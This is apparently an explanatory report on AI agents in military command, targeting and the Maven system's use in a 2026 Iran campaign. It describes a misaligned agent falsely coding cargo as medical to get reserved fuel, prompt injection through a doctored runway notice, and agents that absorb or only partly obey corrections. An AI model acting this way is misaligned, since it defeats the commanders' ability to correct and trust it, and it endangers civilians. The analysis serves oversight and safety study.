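# AI agents with access to weapons, cyber tools and military networks

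## What a military AI agent is and how it can fail

A military AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and a memory, and chooses its own next steps towards a goal that someone in the armed forces has set. The model is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Armed forces are connecting such agents to targeting systems, tools for attacking and defending computers, and classified networks. In June 2026, for example, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Most public evidence on military agents dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from the United States. Other governments publish little, so outsiders know much less about Chinese or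 Russian agents.

Militaries used advisory software long before they had agents. Decision-support software gives a person information or options and takes no further step itself, but in practice the distinction between decision support and agents is unclear. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat agency as a matter of degree. In their account, software has more agency the more it pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, acts on its surroundings without a person in between, and adapts to unforeseen events. Several of the systems they imagine are called "decision support" but choose which sensors to query and revise their advice without waiting for a request. Such software is an agent even if it only ever gives recommendations.

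### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program called the orchestrator. The orchestrator sends the model a text containing the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model works out a next step and returns a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format, such as a request for the weather at a certain airfield. The orchestrator runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the orchestrator reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

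A tool is any function that the agent can call to read from or act on another system, such as a database query or a command to a drone. An agent affects the world only through its tools. Its memory consists of the working text of the current session and a store that persists across sessions and operators. For large jobs, the orchestrator can also start subagents, which are further instances of the system that each do part of the task and report back. Their reports are often in plain prose, which becomes input for the next step. Richard and colleagues put this generic design together from the technical and policy literature, and do not claim that any fielded command system matches it exactly.

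Developers control an agent partly through instructions and partly through permissions. An instruction is text that the model receives and may or may not follow. A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, on which tools the agent may use, on what and with whose approval. For example, an agent instructed not to release reserved fuel could still release it if the model does not follow the instruction, unless the fuel system rejects the agent's requests for that fuel. An agent's scope is the set of systems or targets that people have authorised it to act on.

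Permissions are hard to write because the same tool can have both trivial and grave uses. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes how to reassign units across a theatre of operations. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both use the same kind of software call, so an agent with a tool for reassigning units has the power to do both, whether or not a commander meant to grant it.

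### One supply flight, two kinds of software

Suppose the order is "Deliver the water pumps to the northern airfield by 18:00, and leave the fuel held for medical flights alone." At noon, a new forecast shows that crosswinds will shut the northern runway for the afternoon.

With decision support, a dispatcher sees the forecast and opens a planning program, which lists three other airfields with the flying time and fuel for each. She picks one, calls the airfield to ask about unloading equipment, files the new flight plan, signs for the fuel and tells a truck company where to collect the pumps. The program does the arithmetic using the kinds of data its developers chose in advance, and the dispatcher decides everything else.

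An agent with the right tools could carry the same job from start to finish. At each step a decision leaves the dispatcher's desk:

1. The new forecast arrives on a weather feed and the agent starts replanning. Software now determines whether there is a problem worth acting on.
2. The agent looks up runway notices, the aircraft's load and the truck schedule, and leaves out the engineers' report on a damaged bridge. It has settled which sources matter and when the information is good enough.
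3. It gives the air routes to one subagent and the road legs to another, and each returns a short summary. The division of the problem, and the choice of details to drop, now lie with software.
4. It selects an airfield 60 kilometres to the south, with trucks for the last leg. This is the trade-off between delay, fuel and risk.
5. It files the flight plan and draws the fuel. Here software commits real resources.
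6. It messages the trucks and the unit waiting for the pumps, and so determines who learns of the change and when.
7. It checks for replies, stores a note that the northern runway is unreliable in the afternoons, and stops. It has judged the job complete and fixed an assumption that later runs will inherit.

Designers can return any of these decisions to a person. If the flight-plan tool must wait for the dispatcher's signature, she makes the fifth decision, but the agent still makes the first four, so she signs off a plan whose evidence and alternatives the agent selected. Richard and colleagues count the choice of sources as a separate decision right because it determines what information a commander has to reason with. The stored note matters too. In their example of a naval task group, an agent maintains the picture of surrounding ships from one watch to the next, and the relieving officer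 inherits a mix of its observations and inferences without any way to tell which are which.

### The kill chain and the person's place in it

The same decisions can pass to software when the job is a strike. Officers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result the kill chain, and the usual American version has six stages:

- Find: sensors or analysts detect something that may be a target, such as a vehicle where there was none the day before.
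- Fix: analysts identify it and establish its position precisely enough to act on.
- Track: sensors follow it, so that the position stays current if it moves.
- Target: staff choose a weapon and an aim point, weigh the likely harm to civilians and obtain approval.
- Engage: the force fires the weapon, or uses another means such as jamming.
- Assess: staff examine the result and recommend whether to strike again.

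Two phrases describe a person's role in this sequence. With a human in the loop, the software must wait for a person's approval before taking a given action. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by default while a person watches and can stop it. The "loop" is the cycle of military decisions, not the agent's cycle of model calls, although a designer may place the pause for approval inside the latter. Each phrase is meaningful only when applied to a particular action. An agent might search imagery with nobody watching, track vehicles under supervision, and need a person's approval before any weapon fires. An official could truthfully describe that whole arrangement as having a human in the loop.

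The phrases also don't describe how well the person can do the job. Richard and colleagues argue that to work as a real control, an operator needs an accurate understanding of the system, awareness of what it is doing, the authority to intervene and enough time to do so. An approval button guarantees the authority to intervene, but not the understanding, awareness or time.

### How capable agents are in late 2026

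The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It also gives each task to an agent several times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

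In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) above 16 hours. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models were also getting harder to measure. METR's updated plot adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in *MIT Technology Review*. On the original plot, frontier models' horizons doubled every four months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler. When the blogger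 carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through METR's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in the comparison start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure is a better guide to military cyber work than to interpreting drone footage or a commander's intent. In January 2026, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on a screen, 40 to 100 times lower than for software. Models also lag in judgment.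 For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for anything connected to a weapon. METR publishes horizons at 80% too, but not at 99%, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure. The success rate also varies from task to task. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A good average can therefore hide a kind of task that the agent always fails.

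### Unreliable, misaligned and hijacked agents

Give the order about the pumps to an agent and it can go wrong in three ways that call for different repairs.

An unreliable agent tries to do what the dispatcher asked but gets it wrong, or does it differently each time. Suppose it mistakes the cargo's weight in pounds for kilograms, concludes that the aircraft is too heavy for the southern runway, and sends the pumps somewhere else, so they arrive a day late. On a second run with the same data, it might read the figure correctly. Each step in an agent's work becomes input to the next, so a small early difference can lead to a different plan. Richard and colleagues imagine two staffs who give the same problem to the same planning agent and get different options, though neither staff has made a mistake. The remedies are ordinary engineering practices: running the task many times to measure how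 much the results vary, leaving the arithmetic to conventional software, and checking the result independently.

A misaligned agent pursues something that its principals (the people it acts for) did not want, or pursues the task by means they would reject. Suppose an agent has to deliver pumps by air when ordinary fuel is short, and the fuel system releases the reserve only to flights with a medical code. The agent files the pumps as medical supplies. They land at 17:40, and a test that checked only the delivery time would record a success. More skill would not have prevented this, and a more capable agent might find the loophole sooner. Fixing the problem starts with the model's training and with tests that put the goal and the rule in conflict. It also requires someone to examine the agent's steps as well as the outcome. Permissions could also require the fuel system to check every medical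 code against the hospital's own requests. The studies that Richard and colleagues review suggest that agents drift from their assigned goals under pressure or over long sessions, and that many frontier models break constraints when a test pushes them towards a result. Those studies did not take place in command posts, and it is unknown how often a fielded military agent would behave this way.

An outsider can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in the agent's inputs that the agent treats as an instruction. Suppose a contractor maintains the runway notices, and an intruder adds a line telling automated planners to send relief flights to a strip farther east. The agent reads the notice and complies. This can work because the model receives orders and retrieved data as one stream of text. Checking that the notice has the right format does not show that its content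 is safe. The defences are to control who can write to the agent's sources and to prevent any agent that reads outside text from filing flight plans.

The cause of a failure affects which safeguards work against it. Suppose the dispatcher uses a common safeguard, which is to run three copies of the agent and accept the majority's plan. This should catch the confusion of pounds and kilograms if the agent makes that mistake only occasionally. It offers little protection against the false medical code, because all three copies share the same training, or against the doctored notice, because all three read it. Repeated tests are similarly good at exposing random errors, but they won't include text like an intruder's unless the testers write it.

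Different failures can look identical from outside. A flight plan for the eastern strip might come from a misread map, a shortcut or the intruder's notice, and investigators would need the full log of the agent's steps to tell which. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that reorders priorities during a campaign. It can produce the same output whether it is responding soundly to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent, and testers have no settled criterion for telling the two apart. The paper's evidence is public and mostly American, British and from NATO, so classified programmes may have got further. Permissions help because they work before anyone has diagnosed the fault. If the flight-plan tool accepts only airfields on an approved list, the aircraft stays away from the eastern strip whatever the cause, though the agent's fault remains.

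Deliberate misuse is a fourth problem, and it requires no fault in the agent. A supply officer who means to sell the pumps could order the agent to deliver them to a buyer's town and record them as lost in transit. The agent might carry out the order without error, from an authorised account and with no hostile text in its inputs. It could also pass every test for the other three failures. Armies have long used second signatures, separate record-keepers and surprise audits to guard against dishonest people with access to stores, and those controls have to cover the orders people give to agents as well.

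## Agent Network: software agents that propose targets

Agent Network is a US programme that applies language-model agents to the intelligence commanders use to choose targets. It began as one line in the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The strategy sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Agent Network is the second and covers agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project has a single leader and must show its progress to senior officials every month, and its users must give a first demonstration within six months.

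Hegseth also told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the processes that can block rapid fielding, and he ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive non-statutory requirements. He also wants the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. An agent's test results apply to the model it used at the time, so testers may have a month or less to repeat their work whenever a vendor releases a new one.

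The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the six-month deadline. Officials said in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents would scan continuously and present options "within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the programme with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The contractors named in the announcement are Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System that the Pentagon already uses for targeting, and Lumbra, a newer firm that supplies orchestration software. Lisbeth Perez of the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Officials want units eventually to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own tools.

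The department promised that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That wording places the programme outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The strength of the promise depends on what "select" means. If agents scanned 400 vehicles in a district and presented three as options, and a commander picked one, the department would have kept its promise even though software had ruled out 397 vehicles before the commander chose.

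### What has come out since the launch

In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an unnamed Pentagon official who works on intelligence security described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network and was talking about the whole department, so the remark is not evidence of a fault in this programme. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), which cites Breaking Defense, personnel built more than 100,000 agents in the five weeks after they got access to a Google tool for making them. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each agent would need about eight working years, so the official's concern is plausible.

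The Pentagon appears to have published no test results, fielding dates or performance figures for Agent Network since June. Its announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but the offices that would do this work are short of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete as of April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In a separate report, GAO described deep cuts to civilian posts in the office that oversees operational testing of weapons, and warned that the office would struggle to oversee tests properly if the shortages continued.

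None of this shows that the agents went untested. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the digital and AI office, said in April that a team there was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI workflows. But outsiders have less and less information to check such statements against. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that the office had become the Super Intelligence Office and had removed its current priorities and all but its top two officials from its website.

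### Whether this is still decision support

A person still orders the strike, so in one sense Agent Network only supports decisions. But its agents also search without waiting for a request and settle what is worth reporting. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that such software takes over the judgment that matters before a commander sees any option. She wrote in April, before the launch, and cites the January strategy as evidence that armed forces want agents of this kind. Her subject is agents built on language models that do data fusion, meaning the work of combining sensor feeds, intercepts and reports into one picture of the battlefield. Her argument runs as follows:

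1. An agent has initiative. Older software asks for a person's input at points that its programmers fixed in advance, whereas an agent works out for itself when the evidence is good enough. If it has a record of tree shade changing the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a lower confidence level next time, or send another sensor, without asking anyone.
2. An agent interprets. Suppose a drone's video shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request implies some other number. The agent may treat the mismatch as significant in itself. A person who sees only the conclusion will find it hard to reconstruct the reasoning.
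3. An agent pursues goals by rewriting them. Told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it draws up sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, and reorders them when a new radar track appears. The commander's intent takes effect only in the agent's version of it.
4. An agent has memory, which changes how it reads new information. It might raise the threat level of a quiet sector because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to the commander can therefore get different treatment, and the commander cannot easily tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.
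5. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why a force strikes one target and not another.
6. Human judgment counts for something only if it belongs in an ordinary explanation of why the strike happened, and in its justification.

Davidovic concludes that agents cannot do this work and also meet the demand for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase from the draft text of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats and scholars disagree about what the phrase requires, so she deliberately uses a low standard in her sixth premise.

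The first premise is the easiest to design around. Davidovic points out that a language model has to interpret even explicit rules about when to consult a person. That is true of instructions, but a system outside the model can enforce permissions. If the system that controls the drones rejects any request without an officer's signature, the agent's reading of the rule does not matter. The agent's interpretation of the patrol is much harder to constrain, because no outside rule can establish whether it is correct unless somebody reads the report.

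The fifth premise also needs a qualification, because commanders have always worked from material that other people selected. The agent therefore mostly replaces the judgment of analysts and staff officers. That is still a loss, because investigators can ask an analyst why she left out a report, and her superiors can hold her responsible for the omission.

The argument also covers less than its title suggests. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separately treats software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and autonomous weapons, because each raises distinct problems. Davidovic likewise limits her claim to a subset of agents. Her claim gives no reason to condemn an agent that schedules aircraft maintenance, or a conventional program that only plots radar tracks on a map.

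### Where else a person could exercise judgment

People exercise judgment when they design and test an agent, and many diplomats already accept that human control can come before deployment. Davidovic agrees that people don't have to decide every step. But she argues that once an agent has rewritten the goal and revised its plan from memory, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains why the force hit a particular building. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an Opinio Juris essay on targeting and the law of war, says that model evaluations reveal little about behaviour under time pressure in a military hierarchy, or about operators who come to rely too heavily on the software. Design and testing can provide more of the human control when the agent's job is narrow. Davidovic thinks that human control can reduce the safety risks of object-recognition software on one-way attack drones.

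Someone could instead watch the agents at work and step in when something looks wrong. Davidovic takes this seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of the people who insist on human judgment. But the agents process so much material that she cannot picture oversight that doesn't itself depend on agents. The Air Force's DASH 2 experiment illustrates the volume. Seven teams built AI tools that recommend a weapon for a target the crew has already identified. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour. At ten seconds per solution, a supervisor would need almost 17 hours to review one company's output. If other agents do the checking, the supervisor is judging whether software performs as expected, not whether the vehicle is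 a missile launcher. Davidovic leaves open whether that kind of supervision is enough.

Officials emphasize the person who makes the final decision. Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Davidovic responds with the analogy of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was in the area and that the accused has the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. Although she filed the charges, the officer's omission explains why it happened.

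That account of the mistake seems right, but it does not show that the prosecutor's judgment was worthless. She can ask what else the police have, and a defence lawyer has every reason to look for the video. A commander could similarly have access to the original feeds and an officer whose job is to search for whatever the agent omitted. Both checks take time, and neither will happen if options arrive in seconds and the commander acts at the same pace. The value of the final human decision therefore depends heavily on how much of the saved time the force spends on checking.

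### The case for speed and accuracy

The Pentagon would rather use the saved time to get ahead of the enemy. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March that AI tools can do hours or days of work in seconds while people keep the final decision. It also describes an exercise in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Cameron Stanley, who runs the office behind Agent Network, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. These claims about output show that the software is fast, but not how often it was right.

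DASH 2 did compare quality, and found the tools about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. They also answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working without them. In a later experiment in the series, Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported that crews had workable courses of action in tens of seconds, where manual planning took minutes or tens of minutes. Henley's account comes from an Air Force public affairs office and gives no error counts. It does mention that one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, and that a single change to an algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The fix is encouraging, but the original rate is worrying for software that matches weapons to targets. The experiment also began after the step that worries Davidovic. Crews were choosing a weapon for a known target, so the results do not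 show whether software can tell a launcher from a fuel truck.

Davidovic lists four reasons people give for wanting human judgment: safety, the ability to assign responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. If agents identified targets more accurately than staff officers do, that would largely address the concern about safety, and a military that refused to use them would be accepting avoidable civilian deaths. But greater accuracy would not determine who is responsible for the remaining mistakes.

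Davidovic's recommendations are milder than her conclusion. She considers a ban unrealistic because armed forces and industry already use such agents or are building them. She calls a nominal sign-off "window dressing" and wants governments to stop treating it as the main safeguard. She instead proposes tests of people and agents working together, parts of the orchestrator that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome.

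### Six ways to lose control of an agent

Davidovic is concerned with who makes the judgment. Subramanyam Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, starts from much the same capabilities and asks how a commander could lose control of an agent in the middle of a mission. He describes six failures:

- Interpretive divergence: the agent takes an ambiguous order to mean something that the operator did not intend. An enemy can encourage this with planted intelligence or false sensor readings.
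- Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction and then plans around it, so that its behaviour barely changes.
- Belief resistance: the agent has built up so much evidence for its own assessment that the operator's contrary view carries little weight.
- Commitment irreversibility: small tool calls, each of them authorised, add up to something that nobody can undo.
- State divergence: over a long mission, the operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date, and corrections based on it stop making sense.
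- Cascade severance: one compromised agent behaves strangely, and its peers react defensively. That makes them harder to correct and strange-looking in turn, until the operator has lost the whole group.

Sahoo argues that only commitment irreversibility and state divergence have even partial counterparts in older automation. A drone that follows fixed waypoints cannot misread an order, and a pre-programmed targeting system cannot agree to a correction and then work around it. The core of the argument that agency changes the risk is that a conventional program can have a bug or receive bad data, but it does not form a plan that competes with the operator's. Sahoo overstates the contrast for cascades, since automated trading programs have triggered one another without any language model.

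Sahoo's remedy is to score control continuously. Each of the six failures gets a measure between 0 and 1, the lowest becomes the overall score, and software outside the agent removes powers as that score falls. He demonstrates this on an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. At minute 23 an enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three of the agents conclude that a high-value target is nearby. At minute 28 the commander tells them to disregard it. Two comply, and the third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The overall score drops to 0.58, and the software restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander resets the third agent's beliefs, and operations return to normal by minute 45.

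Sahoo made up every figure in this story, and he says that the measures still need calibrating against real agents. The paper is a proposal and has no data on how often the six failures occur or whether the remedy works. Its thresholds also need work. An agent that carries out 40% of a moderate correction fails Sahoo's certification standard of 60%, but his formula gives it a control score of 0.67, and an alert is triggered only below 0.6. The drones were restricted because of a different measure, the gap between the agents' beliefs and the commander's. If that gap had been slightly smaller, the drones would have kept their power to take irreversible actions while one of them was quietly evading an order.

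### The irreversibility budget in numbers

For commitment irreversibility, Sahoo proposes a budget. Every tool call *a* gets a score *ι(a)* between 0, for something fully reversible such as a database query, and 1, for something that nobody can take back, such as transmitting authority to release a weapon. The agent's consumption after *t* calls is the sum of the scores so far:

*I*(*t*) = *ι*(*a*₁) + *ι*(*a*₂) + … + *ι*(*a*ₜ)

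The commander sets a budget for the mission. When consumption reaches it, the agent must pause and ask for fresh authority.

In this example, an agent has orders to watch a suspected missile launcher and prepare options, with a budget of 2.0. The steps and scores are illustrative, and the agent's permissions allow each step.

| Step | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Search records of earlier sightings | 0.0 | 0.0 |
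| Move a drone off a supply road to watch the launcher | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fly it lower, where the crew may notice it | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pass the launcher's position to an allied unit | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Bring a strike aircraft into range, on limited fuel | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Jam the launcher's radio link | 0.6 | 2.1 |

An officer might well approve any one of these steps on its own. Together, they leave a crew that knows others are nearby, an ally that may fire on its own initiative, and an aircraft that must strike soon or return to base. The commander asked for options and now has only one, which will soon expire, even though nobody authorised a commitment to attack.

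The example also exposes a weakness in Sahoo's formula. The agent pauses once the total has reached the budget, which in this case is after the jamming. A stricter version would calculate the new total first, find that 1.5 plus 0.6 exceeds 2.0, and ask the commander while the radio link still worked. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) takes that approach for fleets of agents in general. A trusted program charges each action to the budget before the action takes effect and blocks any that would push the total over budget. In the paper's trials, step-by-step checks approved every action and still let the fleet exceed its risk limit by up to 48 times. The budget kept every correctly charged run within the limit. The method depends on charging actions correctly, and the paper describes this as an unsolved problem for actions whose effects depend on one another. Sharing a position and moving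 an aircraft, for example, may each be minor alone but grave in combination, which a simple sum will miss.

Fleets need a joint budget because modest use by each drone adds up. In Sahoo's river mission, each of the eight drones has a budget of 5.0, but the formation has a budget of only 25.0. If every drone uses 3.2, the total is 25.6 and all of them must stop, although each has 1.8 of its own budget left.

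Some actions are too serious for a budget to control. If each weapons release uses 1 from the same allowance of 5.0, an agent on an armed drone could transmit five releases before the rule made it pause. Each release therefore needs its own approval, however much of the budget remains. Commanders can also top up the budget mid-mission, and a busy one may do so without thinking. Sahoo adds that an enemy who understood his scheme could feed the drones false data to trigger the restrictions and take them out of the fight.

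The budget would limit agents least in the work the Pentagon has described for Agent Network. Reading a database scores zero on Sahoo's scale, so an agent could search the feeds all day, discard 397 of 400 vehicles and present the other three to a commander without using any of its budget.

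## Maven in the Iran war: how much of the kill chain is automated

Agent Network is too new to have a public combat record, but US forces used Palantir's older platform, Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Public evidence suggests that software did much of the work of finding, locating and ranking targets and matching weapons to them, while people approved the strikes. The system included a language model, though reports differ on how much it did.

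### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage with computer vision, meaning software trained to recognise objects in images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a platform that now combines many sources of data on a single map. By 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. When computer vision detects a possible target in a satellite image or drone video, a yellow box appears around it. A user can select the box, compare nearby aircraft and other strike units by distance, fuel and time to strike, order one to attack, and watch the result on the same screen.

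Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same job used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said staff once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. Harper quoted a senior official who said it had more than 100,000 by September and linked the growth to the war. Many users never choose a target. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool on Maven that summarises the past day's movements in about 15 seconds. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reported that four or five people used to spend hours on that summary.

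### How Claude became part of it

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 it announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude model to classified networks through this layer, and Maven's language-model functions ran on Claude when the war began. Staff can ask the system questions in ordinary English and have it summarise documents they upload. A former Maven technology chief also said that language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

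One component, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants that have tools and access to an organisation's data, so some may be agents. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, one assistant took detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. CSIS does not say whether any unit used these assistants to choose targets in Iran, so the war is better evidence about automated targeting in general than about agents.

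An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats this estimate but gives no measurements to support it.

### The kill chain stage by stage

Officials have described Maven's functions in speeches and briefings, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in Iran, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) collects much of what officials did say. Most of what outsiders know about Claude's part comes from journalists and analysts. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, also describes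 how people review targets. The table combines these accounts, and some entries describe the system's capabilities rather than its observed use in the war.

| Stage | Maven's software, from official statements and demonstrations | The language model, from press reports and analysts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in satellite and drone imagery | Can look for patterns across thousands of detections | Analysts check the labels, and have compiled lists of fixed sites over decades |
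| Fix | Combines radar, imagery and intercepts into one picture | Maven with Claude gave coordinates for hundreds of targets | Reviewers recheck planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike |
| Track | Updates a shared map from live feeds | No separate role reported | Staff follow the feeds |
| Target | Finds the best-placed unit and suggests weapons and lines of attack | Summarises documents and helps rank targets | Lawyers review target lists and commanders approve strikes |
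| Engage | Passes on the order | No role reported | A person orders the strike |
| Assess | Shows the result on the same screen | Can turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes | Analysts judge what the strike hit |

The language-model column is the least certain. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a Washington Post report that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, located them precisely and ranked them. That wording covers Maven as a whole, so it does not show which of those tasks Claude did. Albergotti's sources said Claude had a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by an Air Force officer, calls Claude an additional "reasoning layer", a term too vague to show what it did. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude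 as the main driver of US targeting. The narrower accounts are more plausible, because Maven could detect objects and match weapons to them before Claude was added.

According to official figures, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. They struck 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, and after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, and said that all 13,000 were legitimate. Klare notes that The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

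Speed also protected American crews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That is a strong argument for the technology, since a warning about a missile battery is of little use after half an hour.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for the Iran campaign. The best-known accuracy figures come from 2024 Pentagon data, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, but the software has changed a great deal since then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a November investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's early use in Somalia. It found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm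 to civilians, and reported that harm had increased. An increase during one campaign doesn't prove that the software caused it, but the finding counts against the assumption that better sensing automatically spares civilians.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a lower toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

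The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. The legal journal Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and no other country in the war is known to operate them. In the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen writes that the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment had pointed to US forces within a week. But in July the Associated Press (2026) found that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

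An out-of-date record probably caused the strike. In 2013 the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared one compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, but the targeting database did not reflect the change. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list.

CNN's later reporting is more damaging to the commanders. Its sources said the target-development platform carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. One source added that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but its findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).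 These anonymous accounts may be incomplete, but they are consistent with the preliminary findings.

It has not been established whether AI contributed to the mistake. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile target lists years in advance, and thought that software comparing old and new images might have caught the mistake. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. No one has shown publicly that Maven raised the site's priority or that Claude processed any information about it.

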